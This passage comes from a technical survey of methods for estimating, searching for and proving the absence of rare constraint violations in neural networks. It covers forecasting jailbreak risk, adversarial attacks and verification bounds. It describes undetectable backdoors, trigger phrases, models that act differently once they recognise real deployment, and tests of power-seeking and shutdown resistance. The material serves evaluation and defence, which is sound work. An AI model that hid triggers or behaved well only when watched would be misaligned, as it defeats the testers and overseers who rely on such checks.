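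Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three shapes after rescaling. Under one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel by analogy with training. Taking the riskiest of more and more prompts is a weak form of optimisation, and when developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the average loss also tends to fall in a straight line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Under the other two shapes the line would bend, so a straight line would eventually overestimate the risk if the scores had a ceiling, and would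 underestimate it if they had a heavier tail.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests concerned instructions for making or using 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability as the probability that the model answers with one fixed sentence containing a key piece of information. One run of the model gives this probability, however small, and the model does not have to write the sentence.

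They divided the prompts into test sets (100 to 1,000 prompts) and simulated deployments (10,000 to 90,000), then compared the forecast for the riskiest deployment prompt with the actual value. As a baseline, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts. The average errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

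| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500. The method is therefore usually fairly accurate, but the forecast doesn't indicate when it is badly wrong. Most of the errors were overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates for someone deciding whether to release a model. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the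 error from 2.2 to 1.3, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

The tests of behaviour frequency, the share of prompts above some threshold, come closest to forecasting something nobody has seen. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in $m$ exceeded the threshold, where $m$ is the size of the test set. They used the probability of a single informative word after the model had written the start of the sentence, because few prompts gave the full sentence a high probability. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the error by about half, so a good part of the error came from which prompts happened to be sampled, and a tester with only one test set can't remove that part.

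The forecasts were also tested on choosing whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was better more often. When the results of the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

#### Forecasting real answers

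A model can give the same information in many different words, so the probability of one fixed sentence can be far below the elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and 100 or 500 sampled answers to each. Any answer containing the key word counted as a violation. The forecast's average error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, a factor of 3, for assuming that the riskiest deployment prompt would be no riskier than the riskiest test prompt. When the highest elicitation probability was below one half in the test and above it in deployment, the forecast was above one half 75% of the time.

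These results are much better than the earlier ones, but the researchers had already seen violations. If fewer than ten prompts had produced a violation, they raised the number of answers from 100 to 500, because the line needs ten points. A prompt with no violations among its sampled answers has a measured probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, which can't be used to fit the line. The method therefore works without any observed violations only if the tester can calculate small elicitation probabilities without waiting for violations to appear. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling can estimate these probabilities when the violation is more than a fixed sentence, but it works by producing violations from an altered model.

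Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the model assigns a probability to each answer letter. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each casting the model as an assistant with a particular job and personality. They then asked questions with one option to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For questions where no test instructions had pushed the probability of this bad option above one half, their method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. They acknowledge that what a model picks in a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act.

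The forecasts require test and deployment prompts to come from the same distribution, and the test set to be large enough for its ten riskiest prompts to lie on the straight part of the curve. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets. Forecasting a billion prompts from 1,000 means extending the line by six factors of ten instead of three. Jones and colleagues call this only slightly more extrapolation, which is true of the distance on a logarithmic plot, but they had no data to check whether the line stays straight that far.

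### Recombining activations

If a model always gives its most probable answer, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1. In a test without violations, they are all 0, so there is no trend across prompts to extrapolate. Wu and Hilton (2024) instead look for a graded signal inside the model in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which Parulekar and Liu later reused, measures how often a particular token becomes a small language model's top choice. It covers three models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and Spanish words in random order. Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion, to find the true rates, and selected up to 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use roughly $2^{16}$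 runs, or 65,536. Plain sampling is nearly useless with so few runs, since even a token with a rate of one in 100,000 would be the top choice only 0.66 times on average.

Their main method is *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD). It works on the final activations, of which there are 512 in these models:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that they all have the same variance and no two are correlated.
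3. Find the shortest step from the average activation to a point where the target token would be the top choice, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs, and compute the share of combinations in which the target token is the top choice.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs used to compute the true rates. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that make the target token the output form a single interval, so the computer can sort the values of $a$ and count how many fall inside, instead of checking each combination.

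Suppose the target token wins only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually high, each of which happens for one input in 10,000. If the two are independent, the true rate is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about 6.5 with a high $a$ and 6.5 with a high $b$, but there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that any input has both. Pairing every sampled value of $a$ with every sampled value of $b$ gives about 43 wins in 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the true rate even if the sample contains no violations.

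The method reduces the number of runs most when $a$ and $b$ contribute equally. It then needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$ runs instead of $1/p$, or 10,000 instead of 100 million in this example. If the outcome depends on $a$ alone, combining them doesn't help. Step 3 is therefore a search for an especially important direction, since a typical one would have little influence compared with the other 511.

The method also needs $a$ and $b$ to be independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If a high $a$ and a high $b$ never occurred in the same input, the true rate would be zero, but QLD would still give one in 100 million.

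### Why importance sampling did better

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two forms of importance sampling over inputs. One makes tokens that favour the target more common, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target token a high logit. They also included a simple baseline that fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The table converts their average squared errors in log probability into typical factors of error, so 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

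| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

QLD's estimates are off by a factor of 9, which is clearly better than the factor of 14 for a constant guess but still not impressive. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, and the version that treats each position separately ignores those combinations.

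QLD's main weakness seems to be the independence assumption. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the remaining error was not caused by too small a sample. Parulekar and Liu point to occasional very large activations as a likely cause. These are common in language models and can survive rescaling. They reported that QLD, the older method, gave overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens.

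The comparison also makes all the methods look better than they would in real use. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true rates they knew, partly because their measure of error cannot handle estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu point out that a tester who needs these methods won't have the true rates. The "true" rates are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a relative error of 48%.

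QLD can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one. For a specification with hundreds of constraints, this saving could matter more than a moderate loss of accuracy.

### When searching is hopeless but estimating is easy

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause a violation. They illustrate the problem with SHA-256, a standard *hash function*, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Suppose a model outputs the hash of its input, and the constraint forbids one particular string. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces that string. The only option is to keep trying inputs, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. Splitting fails too, because finding an input whose hash almost matches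 the forbidden string doesn't help to find one whose hash matches completely.

The probability is nevertheless easy to estimate by treating the 256 bits as coin tosses, which gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. This estimate may be wrong for any one string, since perhaps no permitted input produces it. But the probabilities of all $2^{256}$ strings add up to 1, so the average probability over the strings that a constraint could forbid is exactly $2^{-256}$.

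The argument shows that estimating a rate can be easier than finding an example, but not that this is common in trained networks. Wu and Hilton are especially concerned about a model that behaves well unless it detects signs of real deployment. A tester could construct an input distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in use, and then estimate the rate of catastrophic behaviour under it. Random sampling would almost never find inputs that trigger this behaviour, and a search would have to discover what the model treats as a sign of deployment. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident on the strange inputs in such a broad distribution.

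Training the model to lower such an estimate could also help reduce the rate itself. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding violations and training on them, which developers already do. A method that doesn't depend on finding violations could in principle let developers train away failures that nobody has found.

### Estimating without running the model

QLD still starts from a sample of inputs. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to do without one. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights and a formula for the input distribution.

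The average output of a single ReLU is simple to calculate. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 draws. The calculation is harder for later layers because a ReLU's output is not normally distributed, and the next layer mixes many such outputs together.

Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Starting from the inputs, the method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order. The effect of the weighted sums on the cumulants is known exactly. For the ReLU, the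 method uses a polynomial approximation and keeps a limited number of terms. This works best in wide networks, where each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normal.

They proved that, for networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy in about $1/n$ of the time sampling takes, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks with random weights and polynomial activations in place of ReLU, and the accuracy is an average over the random choice of weights. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

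This is still far from estimating a chatbot's violation rate. The theorem doesn't apply to trained networks, because training gives their weights a structure that random weights lack. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, and tracking each further order of cumulants multiplies the running time by roughly the width of the network. There is also no formula for the distribution of prompts people send. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of a second language model and the violation through a third, for example by having GPT-4 judge whether a piece of code contains bugs. That would make the problem precise, but the calculation would have to cover all three models.

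### A failure that leaves no trace in the sample

Extrapolation assumes that future violations will be extreme forms of something already visible in the sample. But a model may also fail through a separate mechanism that no test input activates. In the worked example, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts was 1.7%. Suppose the same chatbot also has a trigger phrase that occurs in one prompt in 50,000 and always causes a violation. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and the fitted line is then the same as if the phrase had no effect. A deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including it, and the highest elicitation probability is then 100%.

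The binomial bounds for random samples don't have this weakness. If none of 1,000 random prompts contains a trigger, the bound still allows triggers in up to 0.3% of prompts, which covers one in 50,000. The line gives a much more specific forecast because it also assumes a particular shape for the tail, and the trigger violates that assumption. A forecast from Jones and colleagues' method therefore can't replace a confidence bound, even when the forecast is much lower.

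QLD usually has the same problem. If the trigger produces activations unlike any in the sample, recombining ordinary activations won't reproduce them. QLD could work if the trigger had two parts that each appeared separately in the sample, like the high $a$ and the high $b$ in the earlier example.

The best reply to the objection is that the mechanism must exist somewhere in the weights, even if no test input activates it. A method that calculates from the weights, such as Wu and colleagues', therefore has access to the relevant information. But it probably wouldn't keep that information, because it tracks only low-order cumulants, which tend to lose details such as a response to one exact combination of many tokens. The theorem doesn't remove this doubt, because it concerns the average error over random weights, and a network with a working trigger phrase would be an extremely unlikely random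 draw.

The objection is more serious for some constraints than for others. Extrapolation seems to suit refusals that gradually weaken as prompts vary in wording, and the experiments on dangerous substances mostly tested failures of this kind. For a deliberately planted trigger, or a model that behaves differently once it recognises real use, a low forecast is hardly evidence that violations will be rare. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line, which would show whether the riskiest prompts are getting worse faster than expected but would not reveal a trigger before someone used it.

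## What does a deliberate search for violations measure?

A random test may never include the trigger phrase from the last example, and extrapolating from that test will not reveal it. A tester can instead search for violations deliberately, by trying an input, checking how close the output comes to breaking the constraint, and changing the input to bring the output closer. A successful search produces a *counterexample*, a specific input shown to cause a violation.

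### Following the gradient

If the constraint has a numerical scale, the search becomes an optimisation problem. The tester tries to raise the score $s(x)$ from the first section until it reaches zero. (Many papers instead lower $-s$, the remaining margin, which amounts to the same thing.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe attacks on image classifiers this way and use *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which works as follows:

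1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each input number.
3. Move every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the score.
4. If any number is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
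5. Repeat until the output breaks the constraint or the steps run out, then try again from another random point.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla s(x_t)\right)$$

At the input (0.5, 0), the toy network's output is 1.0 and the limit is 1.5. The search can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, in steps of 0.1. The gradient is (2, 0), so $x_1$ moves to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the output rises to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The third step exceeds the limit, which gives a counterexample at a distance of 0.3. The robustness radius is therefore at most 0.3, and its true value is 0.25.

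The search can also get stuck. At (−0.5, 0) the output and its gradient are both zero, so PGD never moves, even if it is allowed to search the whole square. Random restarts solve this, because only a quarter of the square is flat and the chance that ten random starts all land there is about one in a million. They help much less in the island example used for multilevel splitting, because nearly every search climbs to the right-hand edge and misses the island.

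Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses, which measure how wrong the classifier is, were close together, with no extreme values. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so 100,000 starting points could easily miss a small region.

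### Scoring a whole trajectory

Constraints on a controller often concern a whole run. For example, a car may have to stay at least 5 metres from the car in front and, whenever the gap drops below 10 metres, return it to 10 within two seconds. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), working with a closely related logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010) showed how to compute the margin by which a whole run satisfies or violates a rule, instead of only whether it satisfies the rule.

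At a single moment, the margin for "the gap is at least 10" is the gap minus 10. When two conditions are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. The margin for "always" is the smallest margin over a period, and the margin for "eventually" is the largest. Positive values mean compliance, which is the opposite of the convention for $s$.

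| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap minus 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Largest value of gap minus 10 in the next 2 s | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | | |

The smallest value is 2 for the 5-metre rule and −1 for the recovery rule, so the margin for the whole run is −1. The run broke the recovery rule because the gap was below 10 metres at 2 seconds and had only returned to 9 metres by 4 seconds. Since the margin is −1, changing every gap by less than a metre could not have made the run comply.

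*Falsification tools* such as S-TaLiRo and Breach search for runs with a negative margin. The tester describes the situation with a few numbers, such as the speed of the car in front at several moments. The tool simulates the run, computes its margin, and uses an optimiser to choose the next numbers to try. Many of these optimisers need only the margin and no gradient, so they work without access to the simulator's internals. But if one rule is in metres and another in radians, "and" compares the two numbers directly despite their different units, and the search may focus only on whichever rule has the smaller numbers.

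### What success and failure establish

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. An annual competition for programs that try to prove or disprove constraints on neural networks relies on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that when two programs give conflicting results, the one reporting a violation has to supply the counterexample. The organisers rerun the input with fixed software. If the input is permitted but the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result can't overrule another program's reported proof. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so an output very close to the limit may count as a violation on one machine and not on another.

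For a numerical input, a counterexample also puts an upper limit on the robustness radius, as it did on the toy network. A counterexample doesn't show how often violations occur, because the tester chose the input for being bad. If the model's answers are random, a single bad answer shows only that the prompt's elicitation probability is above zero. Estimating that probability requires new answers to the same prompt.

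A failed search does not by itself limit the violation rate or the radius, because its steps depend on one another and follow no stated distribution. A thousand failed steps therefore don't give the 0.3% limit on the violation rate that a thousand clean random tests would. The failure is informative only if there is evidence that the search would have found a violation if one existed.

### Learning where an agent fails

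Some tests give only a yes or no, so the search has no score to follow. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a second network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. They studied two agents trained by trial and error, one driving a simulated car and the other keeping a simulated human body upright. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned from earlier versions, which failed more often. The search draws many random starting situations, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

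The table gives the expected number of runs before the first failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets.

| | Search with the predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

Random testing of the typical humanoid agent would take 77 hours to find a failure. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The median of 33 runs does not mean that the agent falls once in 33 ordinary runs. Its actual rate is about one in 110,000. (Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling, to estimate such rates.)

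The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler search, which restarts the agent from situations that caused failures during training, found failures faster than random testing for most humanoid agents. But the assumption was wrong for one humanoid agent. The search found no failures because that agent had learned to handle those situations, though it still failed in others.

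Recording only whether the humanoid fell was partly a choice. It counted as having fallen when its head dropped below a set height, so the lowest head height in a run could have served as a margin. It is unclear how much this would have helped, since the head may stay high until the body has already started to tip over.

### Defences that only broke the search

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that a weak search can make a model look safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper proposing each defence claimed that it resisted attackers who could see the whole network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless for finding counterexamples, which left the counterexamples in place.

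Some defences put a step with no useful gradient before the network, such as rounding pixel values. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the rounded value the same, so PGD gets stuck as it did on the flat part of the toy network. Athalye and colleagues kept such steps when computing the output, but replaced them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a step returns nearly the same image it receives, the approximation can leave the image unchanged. For defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a defence passed the image through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

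The attacks stayed within the limits set for each defence. Of the seven defences that relied on useless gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. Three of these had originally been combined with training on attacks, which these figures leave out. The other two defences both trained on attacks. One kept 15% accuracy, and the other, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, compared with the 46% they had reported.

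Athalye and colleagues list five signs that the search is at fault:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- The attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

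They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to useless gradients.

Standardised attacks make it harder for a defence's inventors to test it too weakly. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. AutoAttack has fixed settings and combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest harmful change, and one uses no gradients.

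A fixed set of attacks can optimise for the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give a classifier extra "dummy" classes, to which altered images can be assigned without harm. AutoAttack counts any class other than the right one as a success, so it pushes images into the dummy classes and stops. The defence then looks much more robust than it is, because the attack's measure of success no longer matches the constraint. Attacks designed for one particular defence can avoid this mistake, but each one takes expert work.

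Software errors can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined, over a range of permitted changes. One of the PGD variants used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Even an attack that scored 100% would only have matched the best result found, and the true radius could be smaller.

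### Success rates need a budget

An *attack success rate* is the share of inputs or requests on which the attack causes a violation. It depends on how much the attacker may change and how many attempts they get. For $k$ attempts with the same prompt, the aggregate-risk formula from the first section becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the prompt's elicitation probability.

Suppose one company tests its chatbot with ten attempts per request and another uses a hundred. If each attempt has a 1% chance of eliciting a violation from the first chatbot and a 0.2% chance from the second, the reported success rates are 9.6% and 18%. The second chatbot appears about twice as bad, although it is one-fifth as likely to violate the constraint on any one attempt.

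Knowing how many attempts were made isn't enough to convert a success rate into the rate for a different number of attempts. A success rate of 10% from one attempt could mean that every request works 10% of the time, in which case ten attempts would raise the rate to 65%. It could also mean that a tenth of the requests always work and the others never do, in which case the rate would stay at 10%. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the success rate for several numbers of attempts, just as Cinà and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change.

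Counting only the final attempts understates the effort behind an attack, because some attacks restart many times or tune their settings on the model under attack. AttackBench therefore gives every attack the same number of queries, counting both ordinary runs of the network and gradient computations. A comparable accounting for a chatbot would include every message sent while developing the attack, the computing time, and whether the attacker could see the weights.

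### Attacks on language models

PGD doesn't apply directly to text, because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. With access to the weights, an attacker can use the gradient to guess which word substitutions would help produce a violation, then try them. Without the weights, a person or another language model writes prompts, reads the answers and revises the prompts. Some attacks spread the request over several turns, as in the audits of published specifications, and others repeat it with variations.

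Developers often train a model to refuse the prompts that a search has found. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers weakly to others. The success rate after such training may therefore be low only because the tester used the same kind of search as the developer.

A deployed chatbot also has safeguards outside the model. Filters may block a prompt or an answer, and the provider may suspend an account that sends many suspicious requests. A success rate measured on the model alone can therefore overstate what an outsider could achieve, but testing only the public product may reveal little about what someone could do with stolen weights.

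### Violations that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that sometimes no practical search can find a model's violations, so a failed search doesn't always mean that the tester needed a better one. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application. The classifier is as accurate as one without a backdoor, and applications that activate the backdoor almost never occur by chance, so the violation rate is practically zero.

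One version of the backdoor uses *digital signatures*. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The classifier checks whether some details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature of the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature.

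In the other version, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The algorithm begins with a layer of random weights. The company draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so adding the secret key to any input shifts the layer's values enough to reverse the decision.

| | Signatures | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
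| Which models | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the tester can use | Inputs and outputs | All the weights and the training data |
| What the tester cannot do | Tell the model from the original | Tell the model from an honestly trained one |
| After seeing a backdoored input | Still cannot make another | Can backdoor any input |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |

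A *one-way function* is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. "Cannot" here means that no tester could succeed with a realistic amount of computing time. In the signature version, a tester who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which the construction doesn't hide, but still can't find an input that activates it.

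The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training algorithm produces robust networks, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Then no fast method can prove that the networks without backdoors are robust. Such a method could never prove a backdoored network robust, so it would make the backdoors detectable.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) qualify and extend this result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that in the lattice-based version with tampered random numbers, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's. A tester couldn't detect the backdoor but could still discover that the network is fragile. Their own construction covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.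 A secret lets the trainer take any input and find a different one with almost the same output, which nobody else can do in a realistic time. Even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell a backdoored network from an honest one, because honest networks contain such pairs too.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the tampering approach to modern image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the key made a ResNet-18 label ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network given the same altered images. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, which a tester might notice if they had a clean network for comparison.

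It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the classifier also gives wrong answers on the noisy copies.

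One way to correct a model's answer on an input is to query the model on other inputs far from it. Suppose an addition program is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result gives the right sum almost every time, even if the program always gets $x + y$ wrong when given it directly. The same method can remove backdoors if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial, but nobody has shown that the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts follow such a pattern.

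Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out this kind of secrecy for a common type of attack, in which the backdoor enters only through the labels of the training examples. The model must learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and its reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance level when it depended on a fully random key.

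The proof doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which a tester doesn't have after a failed search.

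## What can be proved about a neural network, and at what size?

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. *Verification* can settle the question by calculating which outputs a whole region of inputs can produce. If none of those outputs breaks the constraint, the network complies everywhere in the region, including at isolated points that a search would miss. Verification requires the network's weights, a precisely defined region and a constraint written as a formula, and it can take a very long time.

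### Three bounds on the toy network

The toy network from the first section, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, has the constraint $y \le 1.5$. If each input can move by up to $r$ from zero, the highest output is $2r$, so the network complies up to $r = 0.75$. A verifier has to compute this from the weights.

*Interval arithmetic* keeps only the lowest and highest value that each number can take. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between $-2r$ and $2r$, so the ReLU of each lies between 0 and $2r$. Adding the two ReLUs gives $y \le 4r$, which proves compliance only up to $r = 0.375$. The bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because it treats the two terms as unrelated, although the first reaches $2r$ only when $x_2 = r$ and the second only when $x_2 = -r$.

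*Linear relaxation* preserves some of this dependence by carrying formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the network instead of plain numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but if its input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the toy network $l = -2r$ and $u = 2r$, so the line is $z/2 + r$. Adding the two terms gives

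$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + r + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + r = x_1 + 2r \le 3r$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the proof now reaches $r = 0.5$.

The verifier can get the exact answer by checking each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For each combination, the network is linear, so its highest output is easy to find.

| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | $y$ | Highest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $2x_1$ | $2r$ |
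| positive | negative | $x_1+x_2$ | $2r$ |
| negative | positive | $x_1-x_2$ | $2r$ |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

### Branch and bound

A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ such cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to list. *Branch and bound* starts with a relaxed bound for the whole region and splits it into cases only where the bound is inconclusive. For the toy network at $r = 0.7$, it could go like this:

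1. The relaxed bound for the whole region is $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$. This is above 1.5, so it proves nothing.
2. Assume the first ReLU is inactive. Its term is zero, and the relaxed bound on the other term is 1.4. This branch complies, whatever the second ReLU does.
3. Assume the first ReLU is active. The relaxed bound is still 2.1.
4. Split this branch on the second ReLU. The highest output is 1.4 in both halves, which completes the proof.

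This eliminates only one of four cases, but in a large network a good bound near the top of the tree can eliminate an enormous number.

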